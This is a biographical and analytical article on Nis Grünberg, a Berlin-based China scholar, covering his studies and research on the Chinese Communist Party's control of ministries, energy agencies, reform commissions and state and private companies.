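# Nis Grünberg: career and research on China's party-state

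## Education, posts and the system Grünberg studies

Nis Grünberg is a scholar of Chinese politics at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Grünberg studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) makes policy, how it gets ministries, provinces and companies to carry it out, and how both have changed since Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. Political scientists call China a party-state because one party holds the leading government posts, so party and state work as a single structure. Most of Grünberg's publications concern parts of this structure, from the agencies that run energy policy to the party's branches in private firms and residential neighbourhoods.

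### From Copenhagen to Berlin

Grünberg earned a BA and an MA in China Studies at the University of Copenhagen, and also studied at Shanghai International Studies University, the National University of Singapore and Freie Universität Berlin. His MERICS staff biography, *Nis Grünberg*, lists these places without dates. He earned his doctorate at Copenhagen Business School, in partnership with the Sino-Danish Center, a joint venture between Danish universities and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing.

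In the foreword to the dissertation *The Party-state Order*, Grünberg (2018) thanks the China scholar Jørgen Delman for stirring an interest in Chinese politics. The supervisors were Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard, a specialist in how the party manages its officials, and Sarah Eaton, who works on the politics of China's state-owned companies. The Sino-Danish Center and two Danish foundations, the East Asiatic Company Foundation and Otto Mønsteds Fond, provided financial support. The dissertation's three papers, on energy agencies, policy coordination and an oil company, start from a puzzle that had occupied the field since the 1990s, which is why a Leninist party, one that tolerates no rival and runs itself by top-down discipline, kept its hold on power while markets spread and a middle class grew. Many observers in the 1990s had expected China to go the way of the Soviet Union.

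Grünberg stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow at Copenhagen Business School and the Sino-Danish Center before moving to MERICS. The biography gives no joining date. The earliest dated record of Grünberg at MERICS is from 2019, when the institute hosted a debate ahead of the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic and listed Grünberg as a research associate. Grünberg and Kristin Shi-Kupfer, then head of the institute's work on politics and society, opened the event by presenting the findings of a new MERICS study of party and state. Two of the four panellists had ties to Grünberg's dissertation: Eaton, by then a professor in Berlin, and Andreas Møller Mulvad of Copenhagen Business School, whom Grünberg thanks in the foreword for helping to test arguments.

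By 2021 Grünberg was a senior analyst, according to MERICS's podcast *Nis Grünberg on China's party-state capitalism*, which accompanied a collection of papers that Grünberg edited for the party's centenary. In January 2022 Grünberg used the title of lead analyst when answering questions in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Grünberg, 2022). The commission, which advises the US Congress, published a biography for the hearing, *Nis Grünberg*, which adds that Grünberg coordinated research in MERICS's Politics & Society team and had not testified there before.

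Public sources show no change in Grünberg's title since then. The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel gives the same title on its page *Nis Grünberg*, alongside a conference of 14 October 2025, and MERICS's staff list, *Experts*, still had it in June 2026. Whether Grünberg held the same post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

### MERICS and the 2021 sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 to research contemporary China for policymakers, companies and the public in Europe. The foundation is still the sole shareholder, according to MERICS's *Governance*, and nominates one member of the advisory board. In November 2026 that board, which advises the management, included the president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the head of the Asia-Pacific division at Germany's foreign office.

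MERICS's rules forbid it to accept funding intended to control the direction or findings of its research. They also forbid lobbying for specific legislation and give preference to European funders. The institute set these rules itself, and outsiders have little means of checking whether it follows them. Under the same rules, the views in a MERICS publication belong solely to its authors, so a colleague's paper is not evidence of what Grünberg thinks, even on a subject as close to his work as party control of business.

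On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials and one security body over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry responded the same day by sanctioning ten people and four organisations. MERICS was the only research institute among the four. The ministry barred the listed people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and institutions associated with them from doing business with China. It did not explain in the announcement how these measures applied to ordinary employees of a listed institute.

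There is also no public record of how the sanctions affected Grünberg's own access. They would most damage research that needs a long stay and local contacts, such as the doctoral case study of an oil company's local operations that Grünberg had finished three years before the sanctions. Work on the top of the system was difficult even with a visa. In the 2022 testimony, Grünberg acknowledged that nobody outside knows the full membership of Xi's main reform commission, and called top-level appointments "somewhat of a black box to outsiders".

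### Two hierarchies, one set of people

China has a government of a familiar kind, with a cabinet (the State Council), ministries, provincial governors and mayors. The CCP has its own hierarchy, which runs alongside the government's from Beijing down to the township. At nearly every level a party body sits next to a government body and outranks it. In simplified form:

| Level | Party side | Government or business side |
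|---|---|---|
| National leadership | Politburo and its Standing Committee; central commissions | State Council, headed by the premier |
| Ministry or agency | Party group or committee, led by a party secretary | Minister or agency head |
| Province | Provincial party committee, led by a party secretary | Governor |
| State-owned company | Party committee, led by a party secretary | Chair and managers |

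The party decides on strategy and personnel, and the government administers. Grünberg described this to the commission as a hierarchical division of labour, but warned that the description simplifies. The same people often hold posts in both the party and the government. Liu Kun, finance minister at the time of the testimony, was also the ministry's party secretary and a member of two central party commissions. When one of those party commissions sent guidance to the finance ministry, Liu belonged to both the body that issued it and the body that had to act on it.

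Rank within the party matters more than a government title. In January 2022, none of the 25 members of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making circle, was a minister. The party secretaries of rich provinces and cities such as Guangdong and Shanghai did have seats, which gave them higher standing in Beijing than most central government department heads.

In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping and others argued for separating party and state, so that professional administrators could run the government with less interference. Xi has instead placed party secretaries and party organisations more firmly inside state bodies. Grünberg sees the CCP as growing together with the state apparatus rather than taking it over. A takeover would make the ministries redundant, whereas in Grünberg's account they keep their staff, their expertise and the daily work of carrying out policy, but lose the freedom to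 set their own direction.

### The central bank's two leaders

The party secretary's power is hard to see from outside because the same person usually holds both posts in an agency. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, is a useful exception because different people held the two posts for five years.

Zhou Xiaochuan, who retired in March 2018 after more than 15 years in charge of China's central bank, had been both its governor and its party secretary. Zhou's deputy, Yi Gang, became governor. A week later the party named Guo Shuqing, who already headed the new regulator for banking and insurance, as party secretary. Caixin Global's *Financial Regulatory Chief Named to Top Party Post at Central Bank* (2018) explained that every government agency has a party secretary, whose power often equals or exceeds that of the official head. South China Morning Post's *So who's really in charge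 at China's central bank* described Guo as the real boss in areas such as personnel appointments, and Bloomberg's *In Xi's China Even the PBOC Governor Can't Get Around the Party* (2018) ranked Guo above Yi.

Guo was a financial official too, so the party may not have sent Guo simply to watch over a technocrat. A source who spoke to Caixin Global explained the appointment as a way to help the regulator and the central bank cooperate, since Guo would hold senior posts at both. Bloomberg called Guo an ally of Xi in cleaning up the financial system. Four years later, however, Grünberg wrote that observers did not consider Guo a direct ally, though Guo shared Xi's preference for strong party authority over finance.

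The arrangement was still in place when Grünberg testified in January 2022. Grünberg wrote that the bank had some independence but had to implement party policy. In July 2023, Pan Gongsheng took over both posts, according to *People's Bank of China gets new governor* (2023) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. BOFIT judged that the bank, though it had one leader again, still had to comply with the party's economic goals. It also noted that Pan, like Yi, had no full seat on the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials. Although Pan held both posts, he had less influence in the party than Guo, who had held only one, and some commentators took his appointment as a sign that the bank's influence was shrinking.

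### Leading small groups and central commissions

Party secretaries tie each agency to the CCP but do little to coordinate the agencies with one another. Every Chinese organisation has a bureaucratic rank, and a body cannot give binding orders to another of the same rank. Provinces and ministries have the same rank, so if the finance ministry and a province disagree over who should pay for a programme, neither can overrule the other, and the dispute goes up to someone senior to both.

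The CCP has long used leading small groups, party bodies that bring together senior officials from several agencies to coordinate one field of policy. A leader who outranks the other members chairs the group. The members agree on a policy and carry it out through their own agencies, while a small office prepares the papers and follows up. The groups need few staff because the ministries do the work.

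In March 2018 the party turned several of the most important groups into central commissions, which are permanent and more powerful. One of them, the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform (CCDR), first met in January 2014 as a leading small group. Xi chairs it and uses it to set and speed up priority reforms. Grünberg told the US commission that the CCDR has more political clout than the State Council, which is formally China's cabinet. The CCDR's working groups advise the ministries that draft policies, and it has sometimes passed a policy before the State Council or a ministry turned that policy into formal rules. By Grünberg's count in early 2022, Xi chaired at least ten central commissions.

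The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) concludes from this concentration of posts that Xi's preferences have an outsized effect and that national and local bodies must carry them out, because he treats loyalty to himself as loyalty to the party. The chapter draws on the January 2022 hearing at which Grünberg testified, so any agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

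In his testimony, Grünberg is also more guarded about what happens after Beijing has made a decision. Provincial leaders keep considerable authority over how to implement central policy, and in the past they shirked or ignored instructions on energy, the environment and infrastructure spending. Under Xi, the centre has sent out many more discipline inspectors and auditors, some of whom spend weeks going through a local government's books. Grünberg takes this as a sign that ordinary oversight is weak, since leaders who trusted local reports would have less need to send people to check them.

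### Companies and party cells

The party influences business through ownership and personnel. A state-owned enterprise (SOE) belongs to the central government or a local one, and its top managers are party officials as well as executives. The party's Central Organization Department, in effect a personnel office for the whole political system, chooses the leaders of the largest firms. The head of an oil company can move into government and back into business while staying on the same career ladder. Su Shulin, for example, went from chairing the oil group Sinopec to governing Fujian province in 2011.

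This gives SOE managers two sets of incentives, since a decision that costs the company money may still help a manager's political career. It is hard to establish how the party weighs the two. The formal criteria for promotion cover performance, ideology and assessments by superiors and subordinates. Grünberg thought these criteria were unlikely to determine appointments at the central level, where loyalty to Xi had become a decisive factor, though competence in finance and economics still counted.

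Private companies have no party-appointed chair, but many have a party cell, the CCP's basic unit inside a company, neighbourhood or other organisation. The party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work. A cell recruits members, collects dues, runs political study sessions and passes on instructions from the party committee above it. In an SOE, the party committee discusses major business decisions before the board takes them. A cell in a private firm usually has no such formal right, so its influence depends on who belongs to it. A cell whose secretary is the founder or a senior manager can have much more influence than one whose secretary works in the personnel department.

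## Doctoral research on energy agencies, policy coordination and oil companies, to 2018

Grünberg's doctorate began as a study of China's large state-owned enterprises (SOEs) and grew into a study of the political system around them. Copenhagen Business School's *Ph.d. pre-defence seminar "Hegemony and governance in China's political economy"* announced it under a working title that still mentioned SOEs. The companies were hard to study. China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), an oil group, has no stock-market listing of its own and publishes little about how it makes decisions, and Grünberg tried and failed to reach central company officials. He turned instead to the party-state that owns the companies, and put a theory of it at the front of the dissertation.

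### The party's rule as common sense

Grünberg explains the party's survival by arguing that it never meant to give up control of the economy, and that its leaders adopted markets after 1978 as a new way to pursue the goals they already had. In his reading, the party regards China as one society that it has the right to organise, and companies are one of its tools for doing so. Many economists instead treat state and market as rivals, and so see a surviving state-owned enterprise as a sign of unfinished reform.

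The theory comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whose definition of the state included every means by which a ruling class wins the consent of the people it rules. He used the word hegemony for rule that rests mainly on making the rulers' aims seem like common sense, with force in reserve. In the version Grünberg applies to China, the party is at the centre, surrounded by the state apparatus, with the economy and the rest of society further out. The more an industry matters to the party, the closer it is to the centre and the more of it the state owns. The state owns almost all of the oil industry, while private firms have taken over much of retail and manufacturing.

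An official who privately thinks the party's programme is nonsense still consents to it in this sense, and helps sustain it, by using its language and doing the job. Grünberg held about 20 interviews for the papers on energy agencies and small groups, heard mostly official phrases, and used almost none of them. But he took their repetition as a sign of hegemony. This makes good use of poor interviews, though a frightened official would have given the same answers as a loyal one. Grünberg counts everyone who does not actively oppose the party's ideology as indirectly supporting it, which makes it very hard to tell consent from fear or indifference.

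Grünberg reads party decisions, speeches and regulations as the plan of a deliberately designed system. This helps explain choices that look irrational from outside. A 1999 party decision, for example, treated the reform of SOEs as a social project and called for party leadership inside them, which makes little sense if the only aim was efficient companies. However, a plan is much better evidence of what the party wants than of what it achieves. Grünberg also chose not to compare China with other countries because, he argued, its institutions have a particular history and scholars need to understand them on their own terms first.

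### Sixty years of energy agencies

The paper on energy tests fragmented authoritarianism, the theory that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among agencies and regions with divided authority. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg introduced the theory in a 1988 book mainly about energy. The reforms of the 1980s had spread control over money and resources among many ministries and provinces. A large project needed several of them to agree, and they had to bargain because none could give orders to the others. In 2009 Andrew Mertha extended the theory to newer participants, such as activists and journalists who push for particular policies.

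Grünberg went back to the energy sector to see how much of this still held. Beijing had tried again and again to put one body in charge:

| Created | Body | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1949 | Ministry of Fuel Industry | Split in 1955 into ministries for coal, oil and electric power |
| 1980 | National Energy Commission | Never managed to coordinate the sector; closed in 1982 |
| 1988 | Ministry of Energy | Overshadowed by the State Planning Commission; closed in 1993 |
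| 2005 | National Energy Leading Group | Had little influence; closed in 2008 |
| 2008 | National Energy Administration | Took over the electricity regulator in 2013 |
| 2010 | National Energy Commission (new body, old name) | Produced no visible policy, in Grünberg's account |

Each new body needed powers that older bodies already held. From 2003 the strongest of the older bodies was the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, which drafted the five-year plans, set electricity prices and approved large investments. Some 80 bodies shared authority over energy. The National Energy Administration, which did the daily work, had just over 100 staff before the 2013 merger and relied on the state oil and power companies for expertise. Those companies' leaders held high bureaucratic rank and could resist reforms they disliked.

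Grünberg calls the 2010 National Energy Commission a paper tiger, although it looked strong enough to break the pattern. Premier Wen Jiabao chaired it, and its 21 members came from the ministries, the party and the army. Economic Observer's *China Unveils New National Energy Commission* (2010) took their seniority as a sign that it would outrank individual ministries. But its office was inside the National Energy Administration, part of the NDRC, so an agency that the commission had to coordinate also controlled its daily work.

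Grünberg wrongly writes that the commission had never met, citing an employee of the energy administration whom he interviewed on 11 April 2014. A photograph in dbw.cn's *Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao urges development of renewable energy* (2010) shows Wen chairing its first meeting on 22 April 2010. Li Keqiang chaired another on 18 April 2014, a week after the interview, according to EnergyTrend's *China to Reform Energy Industry's Structure for a Better Industrial Future* (2014). The mistake was easy to make, since Caixin's *Li's Path for Resolving Long-Standing Energy Problems* (2014) also described the April 2014 meeting as the commission's first. The commission could still have been weak, but the case for its failure has to rest on how little it produced.

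A comparison with the leading small group on climate change and energy saving gives better support. That group and the energy commission had the same formal status and shared sixteen members, including Li Keqiang, who chaired both, but the climate group produced far more policy. Grünberg points out that its member ministries had to set up their own offices to carry out its decisions, and that Xie Zhenhua, an NDRC vice-chairman and China's chief climate negotiator, ran it from day to day. Both bodies had their offices in the NDRC, so that alone cannot explain why the energy commission did so little. The commission seems to have lacked a senior official with time for it and people in each ministry to follow up.

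Grünberg accepts the theory's account of bargaining between bodies of similar rank, but not the theory as a description of the whole system, because most of the early work dealt with what divides the bureaucracy. He wants equal attention for what holds it together, above all the party's control of appointments and its presence in every agency. At times, he writes, China looks like "an integrated collection of fragments, rather than a fragmented unity". He also thinks the theory fits state companies badly, since it treats them as bureaucratic players and neglects their commercial motives.

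Near the end he raises the possibility that Beijing may not want a single energy ministry. One body with a monopoly over the sector would have great opportunities for corruption, and divided authority leaves room for regional experiments. If so, the paper's main example, the long list of failed agencies, would be weaker evidence that bureaucrats block reform. Only the leadership's internal papers could settle what it prefers. Energy is also not representative of the rest of government. Its big companies grew out of ministries, and the state regards it as strategic, so old institutions probably have more power there than in most fields.

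Grünberg had already published the paper as *Revisiting Fragmented Authoritarianism in China's Central Energy Administration* (Grünberg, 2017), a peer-reviewed chapter in a Routledge volume edited by Brødsgaard, one of his supervisors.

### Leading small groups: symptom or remedy

Grünberg offers the leading small group as part of the explanation for how China gets so much done even though its agencies deadlock easily, and he traces the group's history through official notices. In 1958 the party had five such groups at the top, each made up of a few senior leaders. In 1988 the State Council listed 48 temporary bodies, 11 of them leading small groups. In 1993 it gave these bodies a formal category, "discussion and coordination organs", and abolished 59 of the 85 on its list, but their number kept growing. In 2014 Beijing closed more than 130,000 groups and similar bodies across the country,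 most of them local ones that had outlived their purpose. Grünberg then counted 24 central groups under the Politburo and 22 under the State Council, and noted that 17 of the 46 dated from after Xi took office.

A provincial party secretary can set up a group when a policy would take money or staff from several departments and each has reason to stall. The group's decisions carry the secretary's rank, so every department head has to treat them as orders from above. The group needs no budget or staff quota of its own, which makes it quick to create and, at least in theory, to close.

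The paper's title asks whether the groups are evidence of fragmentation or a source of resilience, and Grünberg answers that they are both. Leaders need the groups because the ordinary agencies cannot agree, and the groups let the system act anyway. But he sees a risk in relying on them too much. If ministries stop settling anything among themselves and wait for a group leader to decide, the deadlock moves to a higher level. A group also has no special means of checking whether its members do what they agreed. An SOE official in Shanghai told Grünberg in 2015 that "something will happen" as a result of the CCDR, Xi's reform group, but did not know what or for how long.

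The notices and membership lists are good evidence that the groups spread and gained formal status, but much weaker evidence that they work. Grünberg does not trace any policy from a deadlock, through a group, to a practical result, and outsiders cannot attend the meetings. Reviewers at *The China Quarterly*, where the paper was under revision, asked for a detailed case study of one group, and he replied that the information would be extremely hard to get. He also classes the 2010 energy commission as a failed group of this type, so a senior chair and the right members are evidently not enough. The paper does not indicate how often groups fail. Even the 130,000 closures are ambiguous, since officials may have set up so many groups because they were useful or because it was an easy way to appear active.

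### The oil company that ran a city

The third paper shifts the focus from Beijing to Daqing, a city of 2.9 million people in the far north-east that grew up around an oil field discovered in 1959. Mao Zedong made Daqing a model for Chinese industry in 1964. Its oil workers belonged to a *danwei*, or socialist work unit, which employed them and provided their housing, schools, hospitals and pensions. The local oil administration ran these services and even the water supply, so it did most of the work of a city government.

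Grünberg uses ideas from the economic historian Karl Polanyi to explain what happened when this organisation became a business. Polanyi held that economic activity is normally "embedded" in social and political relations, meaning that people produce and trade under obligations that markets did not create. He also contrasted "improvement", the drive to produce more, with "habitation", people's need for a secure place to live and a livelihood. The two conflicted in Daqing, where CNPC had to make money, but closing everything that lost money would have taken away the services and jobs the city depended on.

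Beijing reorganised the oil industry in 1998 and brought 87 local production enterprises under CNPC. To prepare for a stock-market listing, CNPC put its commercial oil business into a subsidiary, PetroChina, and kept most of the rest itself. The old Daqing work unit split along the same line:

| | Commercial tier | Service tier |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Daqing Oilfield Company | Daqing Petroleum Administration |
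| Parent | PetroChina | CNPC |
| Main task | Producing oil at a profit | Technical support, power, heating, schools, hospitals |
| Employees | 240,000 | 111,000 |
| Units below it | 54 subsidiaries | 28 branches |

Grünberg argues that the service tier exists to keep the city stable. As evidence, he writes that it employs twice as many people as the commercial tier, which a company interested only in profit would not tolerate. This argument fails because his own figures show that the commercial tier employs more than twice as many people as the service tier. Still, the service tier's 111,000 employees are a large number for a tier that often runs at a loss.

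The boundary between the tiers is also less clear than it appears on the company charts. The commercial tier's subsidiaries include hospitals and a water supplier. A manager there told Grünberg that the two companies had merged and separated twice since 1997, and called the division a "method of book keeping" that assigns the profits to one side. In 2016 Sun Longde headed both companies and was also a vice-president of PetroChina. Two of the city's 13 most senior leaders were executives of PetroChina subsidiaries. Perhaps the whole Daqing operation has both commercial and social duties, and the listed company's accounts leave out much of the cost of the social ones.

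The evidence on jobs fits this better. The two companies together employ about one resident in eight. One manager guessed that 70 percent of the population depended on oil directly or indirectly, which Grünberg thinks is too high. Residents told him that the companies look after local people. One interviewee had come back after studying in Harbin because locals could easily get well-paid jobs, even though the industry was shrinking and outsiders had little chance. The work unit had about 500,000 employees before the 1998 reorganisation, and 150,000 then lost their jobs. Many of those went into "internal retirement", where they stopped working but stayed on the company's payroll. This spared the city a wave of unemployed workers when public pensions could not have supported them.

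It is harder to say whether any of this is party strategy. Grünberg reasons that the head of the Daqing companies, who also sits in PetroChina's leadership, must know about the preference for locals, so the leadership tolerates it for the sake of stability. But an executive may also leave such a practice alone because stopping it would cause trouble, or because relatives benefit. Grünberg could not establish how much family connections mattered. He also cites a 2010 development plan in which Daqing Oilfield promised to serve the party, the national economy and local society. The promise reflects what the company thought its superiors wanted to read, so it does not show how managers chose when those duties clashed.

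He fairly calls the study a "test drilling", since it rests on interviews with three CNPC employees and less formal conversations with about a dozen residents who had experience of the oil industry. The evidence is enough to show that an SOE can carry heavy social obligations decades after market reform began, but not how common this is, especially as the city studied would not exist without its oil company. Beck and Brodsgaard (2022) later studied party organisation in a central-level SOE group, and interviewed enterprise managers, for *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*. The article is a useful second case of the party inside a state company, but it is about corporate governance and so does not test Grünberg's findings on jobs and welfare in an oil town.

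### Bargaining or hegemony

A defender of fragmented authoritarianism could accept nearly all of these findings and still doubt that they call for a theory of hegemony. Fragmented authoritarianism already allows for authority from above. If agencies bargain because none can give orders to the others, someone above them presumably can, and a leading small group is a convenient way to do it. The defender could add that the 130,000 groups show how badly the ordinary agencies coordinate. Daqing would also fit the theory, because after 1998 the local oil units haggled with CNPC's headquarters over how much of their profit to hand over, much as ministries and provinces had haggled over resources in the 1980s.

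Grünberg accepts much of this, and names authority as one of the theory's two basic components. He adds hegemony as a reason why the bargaining stays within limits. Ministries and oil companies fight over money and powers, but they do not dispute the party's right to rule, and a theory of bargaining does little to explain why. But officials' ambition and fear would also keep the bargaining within limits, since the party decides who gets promoted and who goes to prison. The best evidence for hegemony would be officials who follow the party's aims even when they could safely ignore them, and none of the three papers includes such a case.

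A comparison with other countries that have state oil companies and single-employer towns could also have helped. If their governments also keep surplus workers on the payroll to avoid unrest, Grünberg's findings in Daqing may owe less to the CCP's idea of rule than to a problem any government would have there. A Chinese city where private firms provide most of the jobs would be another useful test. Grünberg admits in his conclusion that an approach that starts from the party may overstate the party's reach, and that it "frames variation as flexibility instead of poor implementation". The second point matters a good deal for Daqing, where hiring locals first could be a policy Beijing wants or a habit it has failed to stop.

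## Central commissions and party control of the economy, 2019 to 2022

At MERICS, Grünberg turned from studying the bargaining among agencies to studying Xi's attempt to end it. *The Party leads on everything* (2019), which he wrote with Katja Drinhausen, explains the reorganisation of March 2018, when the party absorbed several government bodies. Its Organization Department took over management of the civil service, and its propaganda department took over the regulator of press and broadcasting. The state's anti-corruption agencies became a National Supervisory Commission, which works jointly with the party's discipline inspectors and can also investigate officials who are not party members. In 2018 the joint agency punished 135,000 officials and half a million party members.

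All the mergers ran in one direction, which is hard to reconcile with Grünberg's later statement that the party was not taking over the state. The explanation seems to be that the party kept the economic ministries and steered them from above through its commissions. A table that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adapted from the 2019 report lists nine bodies that disappeared. They dealt with personnel, training, discipline, media, religion, minorities and overseas Chinese, and none ran a part of the economy.

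Grünberg and Drinhausen explain the reorganisation as a reaction to the years under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Local governments then had considerable freedom and produced record growth, but also pollution, corruption and protests. Xi's answer was "top-level design", in which the centre writes a blueprint and everyone below follows it.

They doubted this would work better. Officials who risk their careers by disobeying have a reason to carry out even a bad policy. Checking on everyone takes time, and Chinese scholars had already warned that decisions would pile up at the top. Each level of the system answers to the one above, so nobody supervises Xi, which the report calls a "key person risk". The reorganisation was only eighteen months old, so these were deductions from the system's design, with little evidence yet of how it performed.

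On 19 December 2019, MERICS published a comment by Grünberg with a blunter title, *Xi's one-party state is smothering what made China successful*. In July 2021, he wrote in *The CCP's nerve center* that top-down mobilisation gets specific tasks done but endangers the flexible policymaking that many observers consider the key to China's development.

### How the reform commission makes policy

The CCDR, Xi's reform commission, publishes more than the other central commissions. With Vincent Brussee, Grünberg used its records for the kind of detailed study of a single body that his dissertation had lacked. Grünberg and Brussee, in *Xi’s Control Room*, describe a cycle:

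1. The CCDR sets priorities in an annual work plan.
2. It assigns each policy to a group of ministries and party departments, which research and draft it.
3. The drafters report to the commission or to one of its six subgroups, which cover fields such as the economy and environment, law, and party discipline, and get further guidance.
4. The CCDR meets under Xi, discusses the finished draft and passes it. Xi gives a speech on the policy's purpose.
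5. Ministries and local governments study the speech and carry out the policy. Local reform commissions, which exist down to county level, report back, and the CCDR may issue new instructions.

The fourth step is unusual because the CCDR, a party body, has no formal authority to make state policy. Yet officials treat a policy as in force once the CCDR passes it, often weeks or months before the State Council or a ministry issues it. Grünberg gave an example at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (2022). To reform vocational training, the Ministry of Education writes a draft, and the CCDR coordinates it with the other ministries and passes the final version. The ministry then announces the policy as its own.

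In *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*, Grünberg and Brussee use the creation of national parks as a case study. The party leadership called for them in 2013. The planning agency, the NDRC, led a pilot scheme from 2015 and reported to the CCDR's economic subgroup while drafting plans for individual parks. The CCDR passed a national plan in July 2017, and the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it two months later.

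This is good evidence of coordination but weak evidence of acceleration, because almost four years passed between the decision and the national plan, and there is no similar policy outside the commission to compare it with. Grünberg and Brussee find that work on priority policies seems to have sped up, but they rely on lists from the central and local reform commissions, which have an interest in reporting progress.

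The counts of the CCDR's work since January 2014 are as follows:

| Up to | Meetings | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | No total given | More than 400 |
| End of 2021 | 61 | 516 |
| 27 January 2022 | 63 | More than 500 |
| Shortly before the October 2022 congress | 66 | 542 |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Together they imply two meetings in the first four weeks of 2022, but the commission usually met every six to eight weeks, so one of the counts is probably slightly off. The totals average about eight documents a meeting, which suggests that most of the real discussion happens beforehand, in the subgroups and ministries.

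More than three quarters of the documents are broad guidance or long-term plans that leave the details to others. Local branches then draw up their own task lists, and some of these are very vague. The 2020 list for Dali county in Shaanxi province had 24 items, including "continue to improve the business environment".

The system also depends on how much Xi can follow. Victor Shih, a political economist at the University of California San Diego who testified alongside Grünberg, estimated that Xi attended more than 300 high-level policy meetings in his first five years, 219 of which Shih could identify from press reports. In Shih's data from late 2017 on, disaster prevention hardly came up at such meetings until the end of 2019, just before Covid-19 dominated the agenda. This supports Grünberg and Brussee's suspicion that fields without attention from the top move slowly. They conclude that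 the CCDR probably shifts implementation problems to other parts of the bureaucracy, and that it cannot fix fragmented authoritarianism in the fields it leaves alone.

### State companies, private firms and finance

*The CCP's Next Century* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2021) extended the subject beyond government to the economy, digital control and national security. Grünberg wrote the introduction and the chapter on party-state capitalism, an economy in which the party steers markets and private firms towards its political goals. Most companies compete and run their own affairs, but the party keeps control of strategic industries and the main flows of capital, and accepts that this causes some inefficiency.

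SOEs employ at least 60 million people and produce 20 to 25 percent of GDP, a share that had barely changed for many years. They dominate energy, transport and public utilities. Beijing can also assign them tasks that a profit-seeking company would refuse. In early 2020, for example, it told the central SOEs to help boost employment during the pandemic. In a 2013 decision, the party had promised the market a "decisive role", and many people abroad expected SOE reform to follow. But guidelines issued in 2015 made party leadership the core of how SOEs are run. In Grünberg's account, reform meant more commercial discipline and more party control, without privatisation.

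The state also invested in priority industries through more than 1,700 "guidance funds", which controlled about $700 billion. The best known, set up in 2014 to build a domestic semiconductor industry, raised over $50 billion in two rounds and invested in both state and private companies. Grünberg describes this as a bet that a few technological breakthroughs will outweigh many failed investments, and notes reports of bankruptcies and misused money. In the summer of 2022 the authorities began investigating the chip fund's head and four other top executives, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The investigation supports the concern about misuse, but breakthroughs could still outweigh the failed investments.

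Private companies make up much more of the economy than state-owned ones, and the party has less formal power over them. Besides party cells, Grünberg points to state investors, who buy stakes and gain information, and to a Hangzhou scheme that sent 100 officials to 100 companies in 2019, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. Leaders also called on entrepreneurs to be patriotic, but most firms did little more than make a show of it.

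Grünberg and colleagues give the widely used figure that 73 percent of China's 15.61 million private companies have a party cell, which would be about 11.4 million companies. But the 2019 report counted only 4.6 million party cells in the whole country, including those in government offices. Both figures can be right only if millions of companies share a cell with others, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many have an active cell of their own.

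Grünberg thought Beijing was unlikely to nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei and would tolerate their size as long as they supported its political priorities. His main example is Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, which held about 1.7 trillion yuan of the 14 trillion yuan consumer-loan market. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticised state banks as "pawnshops". Nine days later regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives, and the company's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest ever, did not go ahead. By April 2021 regulators had ordered Ant to restructure, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and collected pledges of good conduct from 34 internet companies.

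Grünberg reads this as both regulation and political control. In his view, Ant's lending was a real financial risk and the rules were out of date, but the regulators also wanted a show of allegiance. The case supports both parts of this reading. A lender with an eighth of the market would worry regulators in any country. The summons also came nine days after the speech, which makes it hard to believe that politics played no part in the timing.

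Witnesses at the 2022 hearing offered other explanations for the wider campaign against technology companies. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler suggested that the party feared how much these firms knew about citizens, and Shih agreed. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, objected that the party had always wanted control over data, so this could not explain the timing. Ang pointed to the technology conflict with the United States, which from 2018 made semiconductors a priority and shopping platforms a distraction. Grünberg also cited the financial risk from the firms' large investment funds. His explanation fits Ant best, since Ant was a lender, while Ang's fits the e-commerce companies better.

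### Resilience and the 2019 warnings

In the introduction to the 2021 volume, Grünberg describes Xi's aim as an "anti-fragile" China, one that comes out of a crisis stronger than it went in. Much of this reports what the leadership believed after the 2008 financial crisis and the first year of Covid-19, but Grünberg also judges that the party-state was getting better at handling unforeseen shocks. This view is more favourable than the 2019 report's, though he still considers it unclear whether such a system could last and notes that it was spending more and more on security.

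Both views can be right if they are about different abilities. A centralised party can direct money and people to an emergency it has recognised, but it may be much worse at noticing that its own policy has become the problem. China's handling of Covid-19 shows both. After the first outbreak the leadership contained the virus and got factories working again, and China had a record trade surplus in 2021. But in 2022 local officials kept up harsh lockdowns despite the economic cost, because they feared punishment for an outbreak. By May that year the authorities had punished more than 4,000 officials over 51 outbreaks. The State Council and the NDRC opposed excessive closures, with limited effect. This closely matches the 2019 warning about officials who carry out a bad policy because disobeying is dangerous, and it is a good reason to trust that report more than the optimism of 2021.

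### The testimony of January 2022

Grünberg told the US commission on 27 January 2022 that it was hard to identify meaningful opposition to Xi's economic line. He thought observers could no longer divide the leadership into market reformers and conservatives who favoured the state, because the reformers had lost influence or now worked as quiet technocrats. The party had also made Xi's ideas its official doctrine, he said, so open disagreement broke party policy.

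Jessica Teets, a political scientist at Middlebury College, also saw little open opposition, but warned in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (2022) that less information about dissatisfaction does not mean less dissatisfaction. This caveat also applies to the interviews for Grünberg's dissertation. His claim holds for organised or public opposition, but not necessarily for what officials think privately.

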